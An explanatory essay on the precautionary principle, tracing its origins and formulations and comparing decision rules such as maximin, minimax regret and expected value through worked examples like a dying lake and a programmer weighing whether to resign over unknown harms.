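# The precautionary principle, diffuse unknown harms and the charge of selective use

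## What is the precautionary principle, and what are diffuse, indirect and unknown harms?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with possible harm before anyone has proved it. The rules share the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify failing to guard against it. Lawmakers began writing this idea into environmental statutes around 1970 and later extended it to rules on food and chemicals. Asbestos is a standard example of the danger of waiting for proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved a causal link, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

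People also apply the idea to their own lives. Suppose a programmer works for a firm that sells shift-scheduling software to warehouses. She knows of no one the software has hurt and no study suggesting that it hurts people, but she suspects that a business affecting so many workers must be doing some damage somewhere. Whether "better safe than sorry" means she should resign depends on what the principle requires, whom it applies to and what sort of harm she has in mind.

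### From Vorsorge to Rio and Wingspread

The English phrase translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, renders literally as the "principle of prior care and worry". *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994) traces it to a German tradition of good household management, in which individuals, the economy and the state share the work of managing change. It places the principle's origin in the democratic socialism of the 1930s, which seems a little doubtful because German democracy ended in 1933. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* cites a Swedish act of 1969, under which authorities had to show only a risk that was not too remote, rather than that an impact would occur, and a West German clean-air act of 1970.

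German officials distinguish precaution from the older duty to prevent danger. That duty applies when damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability, according to *Precautionary principle* (2021) by Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt. Precaution starts earlier, while the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is still unclear.

Two later wordings dominate the debate. One is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The other comes from a three-day meeting in Wisconsin of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, and appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998).

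| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it addresses | States, "according to their capabilities" | Governments, corporations, communities, scientists and "other individuals" |
| Trigger | "threats of serious or irreversible damage" | "threats of harm to human health or the environment", with no minimum size |
| State of knowledge | "lack of full scientific certainty" | Some causal links "not fully established scientifically" |
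| Demand | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" | Take precautionary measures |
| Burden of proof | No provision | On "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public" |
| Procedure | No provision | "open, informed and democratic", with affected parties present and all alternatives on the table, including no action |

The Rio Declaration requires very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all still complies with it, as long as he doesn't give scientific uncertainty as his reason. He can say that precautions cost too much. Stone adds that hardly anyone in a real dispute argues for waiting until science is fully certain. The disputes are about how much to do given what people do and don't know, and the declaration doesn't help settle that. The word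 "cost-effective" was a late addition to the text. According to Environment Canada's *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Policy*, the Bergen Declaration of 1990 had almost the same sentence but said only "measures".

Wingspread demands more, but its operative sentence doesn't say who must take the measures. The preamble names practically everybody, which does not settle who must act when thousands of people contribute to one activity. Turner and Hartzell try to fix this by requiring precautions from whoever is "doing or contributing to" the activity. But a shopper also contributes when she buys food made from genetically modified crops, which may not be labelled. The programmer likewise contributes to whatever the scheduling software does, but so do the investors and the warehouses that pay for it.

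The other large difference is the burden of proof. Whoever bears it must produce evidence or lose by default. If proponents had to prove that an activity does no harm at all, they could never succeed, because that would be a "negative" proof, which the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* calls impossible. Most defenders want something milder. On the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, the proponent must show safety up to some threshold before starting an activity, whereas under the usual arrangement opponents must show harm up to some threshold before anyone can stop it. Raffensperger, Tickner and colleagues (1998) observe in *The Precautionary Principle* that medicines already work this way, since a manufacturer must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. German environmental law can split the burden. The state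 first needs plausible indications of a risk, and then the party causing it has to refute them. The burden of proof also affects how much anyone finds out, because a firm whose product counts as safe until proven otherwise has a reason not to look for harm.

### Threat, knowledge, precaution

The philosopher Neil Manson, whose analysis Turner and Hartzell build on, finds three parts in most versions of the precautionary principle: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. Together, they require a certain precaution if an activity threatens a certain kind of harm and the evidence for the threat reaches a certain level. Nearly all the disagreement is about which kind of harm, what level of evidence and which precaution to specify.

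It is difficult to decide how much must be known about a possible harm before the precautionary principle applies. The UN General Assembly's 1982 World Charter for Nature sets this threshold almost as low as possible: where people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects, the activities "shall not proceed". Nobody ever fully understands the effects of anything, so Stone reads the instruction, taken literally, as "Don't do anything." But if the threshold is too high, the principle stops applying to the uncertain cases it was meant for. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Steel responds by adjusting the principle's parts to one another. The same version of the principle must not also recommend against the chosen precaution, and among the precautions that pass this test, the least costly should be chosen.

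Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of precaution: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair it. The programmer would be abstaining if she resigned. Persuading her firm to build in a limit on consecutive night shifts would also be a precaution, and quite possibly a better one. So even if the principle applies to her case, it does not follow that she should resign.

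What the precautionary principle requires also depends on its strength. A strong version requires precaution whenever serious harm is possible, while a weak version only rules out uncertainty as a reason for inaction. The Rio Declaration is weak, the Wingspread Statement is considerably stronger, and the World Charter for Nature is the strongest of the three. Not all scholars draw the line in the same place. *Precautionary Principle* (Munthe, 2020) describes the strong idea as a reason to ensure that a possibly very harmful activity does not go ahead until someone has shown that its risks are not too serious, while the weak idea only permits acting on thin evidence when much is at stake.

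A weak version of the principle removes one of the programmer's arguments for staying, that nobody has proved any harm, but doesn't affect her others (the pay, the usefulness of the product, the cost of moving). A strong version would require her to act. But critics say strong versions lead to paralysis, because leaving may cause harm too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Precautions & nature*, calls the strongest versions incoherent.

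Some precautionary principles are rules for choosing actions, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Others are rules for weighing evidence. A toxicologist who finds a dose acceptable in animals will usually divide it by 100 before treating it as acceptable for people. She can do this without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive, because she would rather set the limit too low than too high. Others are rules of procedure, like the Wingspread Statement's demand for an open process. The Rio Declaration can also be read as a procedural rule, since it rules out one bad argument, that protective measures should wait for full scientific certainty.

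"Better safe than sorry" doesn't distinguish between all of these, and the distinctions matter in practice. The programmer could sensibly decide that a faint suspicion is enough reason to start asking how customers use the software, but not nearly enough reason to resign.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Uncertainty" in ordinary speech covers at least three conditions, and the precautionary principle behaves differently in each.

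Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Stone's example is a woman planning a $200,000 house on a hillside with a record of fires. Before building, she can use experience tables to calculate that her expected loss is $200 a year, and because she dislikes the gamble, she might decide to pay $250 a year to avoid it.

Under *uncertainty*, people know the possible outcomes but have only rough probabilities for them, or none. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* gives the example of antibiotics in animal feed. From 1969, officials knew that this use could cause human infections that resist those antibiotics, but they didn't know how likely that was.

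Under *ignorance*, the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. The agency's example is chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Before 1974, no one had considered that CFCs might damage the ozone layer, so no one had assigned that outcome even a low probability.

A single substance can move between these conditions. The agency classes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, as a case of ignorance before 1959 and a case of risk from 1965.

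Ignorance is more than a severe case of uncertainty. Dominitz and Manski (2026) explain in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* that in standard decision theory, the decision maker lists the possible states of the world, and the theory treats anything off the list as impossible. She can add a catch-all entry for "none of the above", but she cannot specify how each of her options would turn out in that case, as the theory requires.

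### Diffuse, indirect and unknown harm

The programmer's worry combines three features that are easy to confuse.

Suppose a bank takes one cent too much from each of ten million accounts. Its customers lose $100,000 in total, but none of them notices. This harm is *diffuse*, meaning that it is spread so thinly over so many people that no single victim or contribution stands out. But it is direct, because the bank takes the money itself, and known, because anyone with the ledger can calculate the exact loss.

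Diffuse harm can be severe for the people it affects. Some exposures raise the rate of a common disease by half. David Gee notes in the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* that an increase that looks this modest can mean a great deal of harm when the disease is already common. If 1,500 people in a city fall ill instead of 1,000, there are 500 extra cases, but no patient can show that theirs is one of them. The harm is diffuse because the added risk is spread thinly across many people, though the illness itself may be terrible. The Rio Declaration refers to "serious" damage without specifying whether to judge seriousness by the total harm or by each person's share.

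*Indirect* harm reaches its victims through other people's choices or a long causal chain. If the scheduling software hurts anyone, it does so through a manager who uses it to cut rest breaks or publish rotas the night before. The law's usual remedy is to sue after an injury. Stone observes that this works best when victims can identify the responsible party, bring it to court, prove it liable and make it pay. A long causal chain can prevent victims from identifying the responsible party or proving it liable, which is one of the better reasons for having rules that apply before harm occurs.

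An *unknown* harm is one that the agent cannot specify beforehand. "Rotating shifts may be ruining people's sleep, though I can't say how often" is about a specific harm of unknown probability, whereas "It must be doing something to somebody" is about an unknown harm. Whether a harm is unknown depends partly on who is asking. A sleep researcher might readily name a harm that the programmer cannot, in which case the programmer's first precaution is to consult the researcher.

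Official definitions of precaution differ on whether it covers unknown harms. According to the OECD's summary, the European Commission's 2000 guidance requires possible negative effects to be identified before the principle is invoked, and a UNESCO advisory commission excludes hypothetical effects. By those standards, the programmer's worry is not yet enough to invoke the principle. The European Environment Agency, by contrast, reserves the word "precaution" on its own for action against surprises, where nobody can say what the harm will be.

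The harm from CFCs was at first diffuse, indirect and unknown. For someone filling spray cans in a factory in 1970, each can held a minute share of the world's output. The gas reached the air only when customers pressed the button, and it damaged the stratosphere years later. Nobody had yet described that damage. The warning of 1974 did so, but the harm remained as diffuse and indirect as before. Johnson & Johnson stopped using CFCs in its aerosols in 1977, eight years before the discovery of the ozone hole. The company was taking precautions against a harm that had been described, whereas the worker in 1970 had no comparable warning.

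### From the regulator to one person

The Rio Declaration was written for states, and Munthe also writes mainly about public policy. The Wingspread Statement also covers individuals, though, and Raffensperger and colleagues list consumer choices among the places to exercise precaution. They commend the smokers who quit before the link with lung cancer was conclusive. Those smokers had mounting evidence of a specific disease and were protecting themselves, whereas the programmer would be protecting strangers from something she cannot describe. Munthe offers a closer precedent when he notes that ordinary morality already condemns reckless or negligent conduct that imposes significant risks on other people. A private duty of precaution is therefore not odd, but an individual lacks most of the means that make the principle workable for a government.

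The employee has no public process. The Wingspread Statement calls for including affected parties, but she decides alone, with no warehouse worker present. She also has less information than a regulator, who can order a firm to produce data or restrict a product while studies run. The Umweltbundesamt counts measures aimed purely at gathering information among the legitimate responses, but an employee can only read what is on the company's servers and ask around. This makes it hard to apply the burden of proof to her decision. If she, as the proponent, must show that her work is safe, she will almost always fail, more because she lacks data than because the work is harmful.

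The programmer also has a personal stake in the answer. A good salary makes it easy to conclude that the software is harmless. A tedious job or a bad manager makes it easier to conclude the opposite, and resigning on principle feels better than resigning out of boredom. The European Environment Agency described a related imbalance in *Late lessons from early warnings*, which says that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and clearly allocated, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and fall on no one in particular. A government can spread the cost of prevention over an industry or taxpayers, but a programmer who quits pays it herself in lost wages.

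Her influence is also small, because her resignation only creates a vacancy, while a ban would stop the activity. If an equally capable programmer replaces her within a month, the warehouses get the same software and the same rotas. How much her leaving achieves depends on her *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would do the same work and cause the same harm in her place.

Regulators also face outside checks that individuals do not. The Commission's guidance requires precautionary measures to be consistent with similar measures already taken and open to review as evidence comes in. Trading partners and courts can challenge a government on both points. No one reviews the programmer's decisions in this way, and she may give up her job over a harm she cannot name but order a parcel from one of the warehouses that same evening.

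## How does the principle choose an action when probabilities are missing?

Someone who accepts that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction still has to choose between options. If she knew the probability of each outcome, she could multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. Without probabilities she needs another rule, and the available rules give different answers even to a problem with two options and three possible states of the world.

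### A dying lake

In *The Limits of Precaution*, Hansson (1997) describes a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add a large amount of iron acetate to the water or do nothing. Some scientists think the lake will survive with the additive and die without it. Others think it will recover by itself, and a third group thinks it will die either way. All agree that the additive will harm land animals that drink the water, though less seriously than the loss of the lake. Suppose the death of the lake scores −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

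| Score | Only the additive saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

If the lake dies despite the additive, the two losses add up to −17. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which reproduces the example, misprints the first −5 as 5.)

Under maximin, the authorities would compare the worst scores, −17 and −12, and do nothing. A rival rule, *minimax regret*, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a given state is the gap between its score and the best score available in that state.

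| Regret | Only the additive saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, the authorities should add the iron acetate. Hansson prefers maximin, because adding it could lead to a worse result than leaving the lake alone, and he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst outcome. In the encyclopedia's summary, Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend minimax regret because they want a rule that also gives some weight to forgone benefits.

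Maximin looks like an odd way to be careful about the lake, because its answer depends on the column in which the lake dies anyway and the authorities can affect only the animals. The column in which they could have saved the lake has no effect on the answer.

But to use minimax regret, the authorities need to know how much worse one outcome is than another, whereas for maximin they only have to rank the outcomes from best to worst. The size of these differences can change the decision. If they scored the harm to the animals at −7, the largest regret would be 7 for adding and 5 for doing nothing, so under this rule they should leave the lake alone.

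### When maximin makes sense

Hardly anyone defends maximin as a rule for every decision. Suppose one investment yields 7 in good times and 6 in bad times, while another yields 15 in good times and 5 in bad times. Maximin selects the first, which gives up 8 in good times to gain 1 in bad times. It would do so even if good times had a probability of 99%, which would make the average yields 6.99 and 14.9. The choice could be sensible for an investor who would go bankrupt at anything below 6, but maximin selects the same investment whether or not she would.

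The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. Nobody knows how likely the outcomes are, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

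Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. Stone describes a woman with a $200,000 house on a fire-prone hillside. Losing it uninsured might ruin her, which is unacceptable, and the threat is credible because the fires are on record. Insurance costs her only $250 a year, and she cares little about keeping that money compared with keeping a home. Those three conditions hold, but the condition that likelihoods be unknown fails, because experience tables put her chance of losing the house at 1 in 1,000 a year.

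The homeowner doesn't need maximin anyway. If losing the house would hurt her more than 1,000 times as much as paying the premium, she should insure under ordinary expected utility theory. If the same house were in a country that keeps no fire records, all four conditions would hold. She could not calculate the expected utility of insuring there, but she could still use maximin, which favors insuring, and that seems right.

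Gardiner's restrictions exclude the dying lake, the case in which maximin looked strangest. Maximin guarantees the authorities a score of −12, meaning a dead lake, and people who care about the lake care very much about doing better than that.

These conditions don't settle the hard cases. On climate change, Gardiner thinks that people who disagree about precaution mostly disagree about whether the conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable. The requirement that outcomes be realistic is also hard to apply. Hansson agrees that a maximin reasoner has to exclude far-fetched scenarios, but finds it difficult to decide in a principled way which scenarios those are.

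### Striking out options and fitting the remedy to the threat

In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a rule that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excludes every act with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. The decision maker then needs another rule to choose among the remaining acts.

The choice depends on where the level is set. If the authorities at the lake set it at −15, they rule out the additive and must do nothing. If they set it at −10, they rule out both options and have none left. A non-zero probability is also a very low threshold for ruling out an option. Every drive to work has some probability of killing a pedestrian, so a commuter who counted one death as below the level could never drive.

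The economist Alan Randall leaves more room for judgement. In his general form of the principle, if the evidence of a threat is stronger than some level E and the threat is more serious than some level T, the principle calls for a remedy more potent than some level R. A threat here is a chance of harm, so its seriousness depends on both the size of the harm and its likelihood. Someone has to set the three levels for each kind of case.

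Randall does explain how the choice of remedy should depend on the evidence and the threat. A good remedy protects people and produces evidence about the threat. When a remedy is more likely to produce evidence, weaker existing evidence and a smaller threat are enough to justify trying it. This is one reason a faint suspicion could justify the programmer in asking customers about their rotas but not in resigning, since by resigning she would learn nothing and lose access to the customers.

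Daniel Steel starts from a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. He then chooses the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle from contradicting itself. The precaution must also be proportionate, which in his account requires *consistency* (the version of the principle that recommends it must not also forbid it) and *efficiency* (no cheaper precaution would be enough).

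The lake example illustrates the consistency and efficiency tests. Suppose the authorities want to prevent any harm to wildlife that at least one group of scientists takes seriously. They must then add the iron acetate, because the lake may die without it, and must not add it, because it harms land animals, so this version of the principle fails the consistency test. Suppose instead that they aim only to save the lake. None of the scientists thinks the additive endangers the lake, so under the same standard of evidence the authorities should add it, and they have no conflicting reason not to. If half the dose would work as well and cost less, the efficiency test requires half the dose.

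So Steel's method can favour the additive where maximin rejects it. But someone must first decide that the lake is the target and that the animals' health comes second, because the principle doesn't determine either.

### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson rejected precautionary rules for choosing actions three years after proposing one himself. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) proves two theorems meant to show that no version of the principle can reasonably govern decisions with possible fatal outcomes. The more powerful theorem has four premises, which *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (Peterson 2007) restates in everyday terms.

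The premise *Precaution* represents the principle itself. When two acts have equally bad fatal outcomes, one should prefer the act whose fatal outcome is less likely. "Fatal" here means bad enough for the principle to apply. The most careful version of the premise applies only when neither fatal outcome is negligibly unlikely and the difference in likelihood is large enough. Peterson thinks no advocate of the principle could reasonably reject a requirement this weak.

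*Dominance* favours an act that will turn out no worse than the alternatives, whatever happens. For example, someone who feels ill has a pill that she has already paid for, can't save for later and can take without side effects. She should take it, because she will be at least as well off whether or not it cures her.

*Total order* requires the decision-maker to be able to rank any two acts. The ranking must also be transitive, so if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.

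*Archimedes* is about trade-offs. If a middling outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, the act gets slightly worse, and some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome would make up for this exactly. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, illustrates it with numbers adapted from Steel. Treat −10 as the fatal outcome:

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
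|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Modified act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 lowers the average by half a point, and moving ten from −10 to −5 raises it by half a point. By Archimedes, the two acts are equally good. But the fatal outcome is ten percentage points less likely under the modified act, and if that gap is large enough to matter, Precaution requires preferring the modified act. This contradicts the verdict from Archimedes. Peterson's proof uses rankings of likelihood instead of percentages, but it rests on the same conflict.

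Peterson concludes that Precaution must be rejected, because he considers the other three premises fundamental to rational choice. But one of those three, Archimedes, is much less secure than the other two. Boyer-Kassem points out that Peterson introduced it in the 2006 paper for this theorem. Someone who thinks that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe will reject Archimedes. On that view, Peterson has shown that the principle conflicts with a kind of trade-off that some of its defenders never accepted, not that it contradicts itself.

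Boyer-Kassem also attacks the Precaution premise because it compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome. Suppose a repair team must fix a leak at a nuclear plant. One method kills the team in one scenario, with a probability of 10%. Another kills them in eight separate scenarios of 4% each, or 32% in all. Because 4% is less than 10%, the premise favours the second method, which is more than three times as likely to kill the team. Peterson's defenders can answer that the eight scenarios should count as one, since they end the same way, but this doesn't help when the fatal outcomes differ, so the premise is reliable only where each act has one fatal outcome.

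Randall's reply is more general. He says Peterson assumes that one can list all the possible outcomes, rank them completely and estimate at least their relative likelihoods, which are ideal conditions for ordinary risk management. Randall is not surprised that a principle meant for situations without such knowledge does badly when the knowledge is available. Peterson has answered that the theorem requires only that the comparisons can be made, not that the decision maker knows how to make them. This answer defends the theorem, but decision makers can't use a ranking they don't know.

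Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rules out several of these ways of avoiding the contradiction. He allows that some events can't be compared in likelihood and some options can't be compared in value. Instead of a ranking, he assumes only that a decision maker can say which options on a menu are acceptable. He drops Dominance and Total order, and weakens Archimedes to the claim that, in at least one pair of acts, the one that makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely is still acceptable. Under the corresponding version of Precaution, such an act is never acceptable, so the two directly contradict each other.

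Given this short proof, a defender can either hold that no benefit ever makes a sufficiently greater risk of catastrophe acceptable or give up Precaution as a strict rule. Stewart also generalises Peterson's cruder theorem, which is about a principle based only on the total chance of catastrophe. If two policies each carry a 10% chance of disaster, but the disaster would probably kill a thousand people under one and a million under the other, the crude principle treats both as acceptable. That is plainly wrong, but Stewart notes that the principle's defenders could drop the clause that implies it.

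He does not extend the result to ignorance, where the list of outcomes is incomplete. The outcomes can be provisional and vague, but there must be some. He doubts that the precautionary principle has any interesting application without them.

Peterson wants to keep the principle as a rule about belief. In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in a London drug trial received a new antibody, TGN1412, at almost the same time and became critically ill. Peterson argues that if the investigators had believed the drug was dangerous until they had sound evidence of its safety, they would not have given it to everyone at once. But he thinks the principle would prohibit most clinical trials if it were used to choose actions. A follower of Steel could reply that treating one volunteer at a time is the kind of easy precaution that a proportionate rule would choose.

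### Trading catastrophe against ordinary goods

Most defenders of the principle accept that a large enough benefit can justify some increase in the risk of a catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, gives the example of artificial intelligence research, which people who have heard warnings of catastrophe still support for the sake of safer roads and better medical diagnosis. To allow such trade-offs, he argues, the principle must either exempt small increases in catastrophic risk or permit any risk below some threshold, and both provisos cause problems.

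Suppose a planner ignores increases in risk of less than one percentage point. She starts with a policy that carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and accepts a large benefit in exchange for an extra 0.4 points of risk. After five such trades, the risk is 4%. This two-point increase is too large to ignore, so under the principle she should now prefer the policy she began with. She prefers each policy to the one before it, but also prefers the first to the last. These preferences violate transitivity, and if she acts on them she can cycle through the same policies repeatedly.

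A threshold avoids the circle, but it can allow risks one at a time that it would rule out together. Suppose the planner accepts any risk of catastrophe up to 1%, and farmers apply to use three useful chemicals, each with a risk of 0.4%. She approves each of them, but together they carry a risk of about 1.2%, so she should reject the set. Hansson had already observed that "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness," and Stefánsson shows that this can happen even if the chemicals don't interact. To be safe, the planner would have to consider together every chemical that anyone will ever propose, which nobody can do.

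The threshold problem seems less damaging in theory. Risks add up, so any rule with a cut-off will sometimes treat a whole differently from its parts, and Stefánsson grants that defenders might accept this. But it matters a great deal for diffuse harm. If ten thousand people each contribute a small risk, a threshold applied to each person separately permits them all to continue. The programmer's share of whatever harm the software does would fall below almost any threshold, and so would everyone else's.

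Defenders of the principle can still reject trade-offs between benefits and catastrophic risk. Stefánsson finds it too implausible that no benefit could justify any increase in that risk, but he admits he has little hope of persuading people who believe it.

### Rough probabilities

The main alternative is to estimate rough probabilities anyway and compare expected values. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues for this using the example of two new pesticides. After one preliminary study of each, pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer, while B shows no sign of it. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise must treat both as serious carcinogens and spend as much on controlling B as on controlling A. Tomasik thinks it more useful to say that A has a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance than to give both a chance of 1.

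The example works against the crude rule Tomasik has in mind, which he says may not be the principle as specialists define it. It does less to show that anyone needs numbers, because a regulator can put A ahead of B just by judging that A is more likely to be dangerous. She needs numbers when she compares a pesticide with the cost of banning it. Suppose a carcinogenic pesticide would do 100 units of damage and a ban costs 50. If the chance of being carcinogenic is 0.9 for A and 0.4 for B, the expected damage is 90 for A and 40 for B, so she bans A and allows B. If B's chance were 0.6, she would ban both. Tomasik concedes that such figures are inexact and somewhat arbitrary, but he thinks assuming one particular result is even more arbitrary.

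Adding the additive to the lake loses 5 points for certain and gains 12 if it is what saves the lake. To maximize expected value, the authorities only need to judge whether the chance of this is above 5 in 12, or about 42%, and should add it if they think so. Many people could say whether they thought a treatment had a better than 42% chance of working, even if they couldn't defend a precise figure.

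For cases where the authorities have no idea how probable each outcome is, the philosopher Greg Bognar combines expected utility with the principle of indifference, which treats all outcomes as equally probable when nobody has information to the contrary. He argues that this gives the same results as Gardiner's version of maximin wherever that version applies, and that it also works in other cases. If each scientific opinion has a one-third chance of being right, adding scores −9 on average and doing nothing scores −8, so the authorities should do nothing.

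Now suppose the scientists who think the additive works split into two camps over how it works. There are now four opinions instead of three, so each gets a probability of one quarter. Adding now averages −8 and doing nothing −9. The recommendation has flipped, although nobody has learned anything about whether the additive works. Hansson calls the underlying mistake the "tuxedo fallacy": people reason as if they knew the odds, as they would at a casino table, when they don't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same criticism of Bognar's proposal.

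Stewart describes a way to use probabilities without pretending to have a single correct set. The decision maker first keeps every option that comes out best on at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Among those, she picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose two experts advise on the lake:

| | Only the additive saves it | Recovers anyway | Dies anyway | Expected value of adding | Expected value of doing nothing |
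|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 60% | 20% | 20% | −7.4 | −9.6 |
| Expert B | 20% | 50% | 30% | −8.6 | −6.0 |

Each option is best according to one of the experts, so both remain. The lowest expected value is −8.6 for adding and −9.6 for doing nothing, so the authorities add the iron acetate. The rule is cautious, but it reverses the choice made by plain maximin because it takes into account how likely each expert thinks the bad columns are. Other philosophers reverse Stewart's order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected utility, which will suit people who mostly trust precaution rather than expected utility.

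The rule that the legal scholar Farber (2012) proposes in *Uncertainty* needs even less information. It uses the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, and a degree of pessimism between 0 and 1 that sets the weight on the worst. If one model predicts $1 billion of harm from a project, another predicts $10 billion, and nobody knows which to believe, a pessimism of 0.8 gives $8.2 billion. The rule has the advantage that politicians can understand its inputs, but it ignores all outcomes between the extremes and any information about when each option does well. At the lake, doing nothing has both the better best case (0 against −5) and the better worst case (−12 against −17). Farber's rule therefore favours doing nothing at every degree of pessimism, even if all the authorities' experts are nearly sure that the additive would save the lake.

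Counting benefits doesn't always weaken the case for caution. Farber recommends less precaution about nanotechnology than about climate change, but Tomasik, who is writing about the more speculative molecular kind, recommends a great deal. He argues that if the technology works, people can enjoy it for billions of years, so they lose little by delaying it, whereas a mistake might do permanent damage. He thinks expected value already justifies going slowly with fundamentally new technologies, and that a separate precautionary principle adds nothing.

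### What each rule needs to know

| Rule | Inputs | Answer at the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | All relevant outcomes, ranked from best to worst | Do nothing |
| Minimax regret | The same outcomes, with the size of the differences | Add |
| Peterson's striking-out rule | The possible outcomes of each act and a cut-off | Depends on the cut-off |
| Randall's form | Evidence of a threat, and levels for evidence, threat and remedy | Open until someone sets the levels |
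| Steel's version | A safety target, a standard of evidence and the cost of each precaution | Add, if the target is the lake's survival |
| Expected value | A value and a rough probability for each outcome | Add, if the chance that only the additive saves the lake exceeds about 42% |
| Stewart's two steps | Values and a range of reasonable probabilities | Add, with the two experts above |
| Farber's rule | The best and worst plausible outcomes and a degree of pessimism | Do nothing |

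The rules require different amounts of information about how likely the harm is, but all eight need some description of the harm to be of much use. Suppose the programmer draws up a table for staying and resigning, with one column headed "unknown harm". She can't score staying, and she can't score resigning either, since her replacement or her next employer may also do harm that she can't describe. Without scores, she can't rank the two options, as maximin requires, or subtract one score from the other, as minimax regret requires.

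Expected value doesn't help her either, because she lacks the values as well as the probabilities. If she has no adequate basis for judging which choice has the better total consequences, she is what philosophers call clueless. Gardiner's conditions exclude her worry, since she can't show that a harm is realistic without saying what it is. Stefánsson observed in 2018 that nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete.

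Randall's form at least lets her act, because a remedy can include gathering information. If the customers' rotas showed that the usual gap between shifts had fallen from twelve hours to eight, she could write a harm at the head of the column and start to estimate the rest.

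## Can precaution guide anyone about harms that nobody can name?

Suppose the programmer checks her customers' rotas and finds nothing wrong, but still feels that software affecting so many people must be hurting somebody. If she knows nothing about its remote effects, she has as much reason to expect hidden benefits as hidden harms. A changed shift might put a man on the road when a lorry skids, or it might keep him at home and spare him the accident.

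Resigning has unknown effects too. Even if she could show that the unknown effects of work are mostly bad, that would give her a reason to resign only if her present job had more or worse effects of this kind than whatever she did next.

### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, imagines stopping on the way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then a consequence of helping the old lady.

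The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that effects like these leave people clueless about which of two acts has the better consequences, because the effects are far larger than any that people can foresee and nobody can tell whether they are good or bad. Lenman aimed the argument at consequentialism, the view that only consequences make acts right or wrong. Greaves thinks it matters for any plausible moral theory, because every such theory gives consequences some weight.

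An act's effects on who is born tend to multiply over time rather than fade, and its good and bad effects cancel out only roughly. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, their total will on average be about 80 away from zero. With a million effects, the average distance is about 800. If helping the old lady is worth 1, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly matter more.

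Greaves agrees with Lenman about actual consequences. But people have to choose based on expected consequences, and she thinks the unforeseen effects cancel out in those. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which *not* helping her does. A total of +80 is as likely as −80, so the average is zero and the benefit to the old lady decides the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

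Her reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which was unstable in the case of the dying lake, where splitting one scientific camp in two reversed the decision. Lenman rejects the principle for this kind of reason. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right. Someone who knows only that a coin is about to land should give heads a probability of one half, and statisticians rely on similar assumptions when they analyse medical trials. The old lady's case also seems safer than the lake, because its stories come in matching pairs. If one story is split into two versions, its counterpart can be split in the same way, which preserves the balance.

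If the programmer worries only that something might happen to somebody, then by Greaves's reasoning the worry should not affect her decision. Each unknown harm of staying has an exact counterpart among the unknown harms of leaving, so the programmer should decide based on what she does know, such as the pay and the usefulness of the product.

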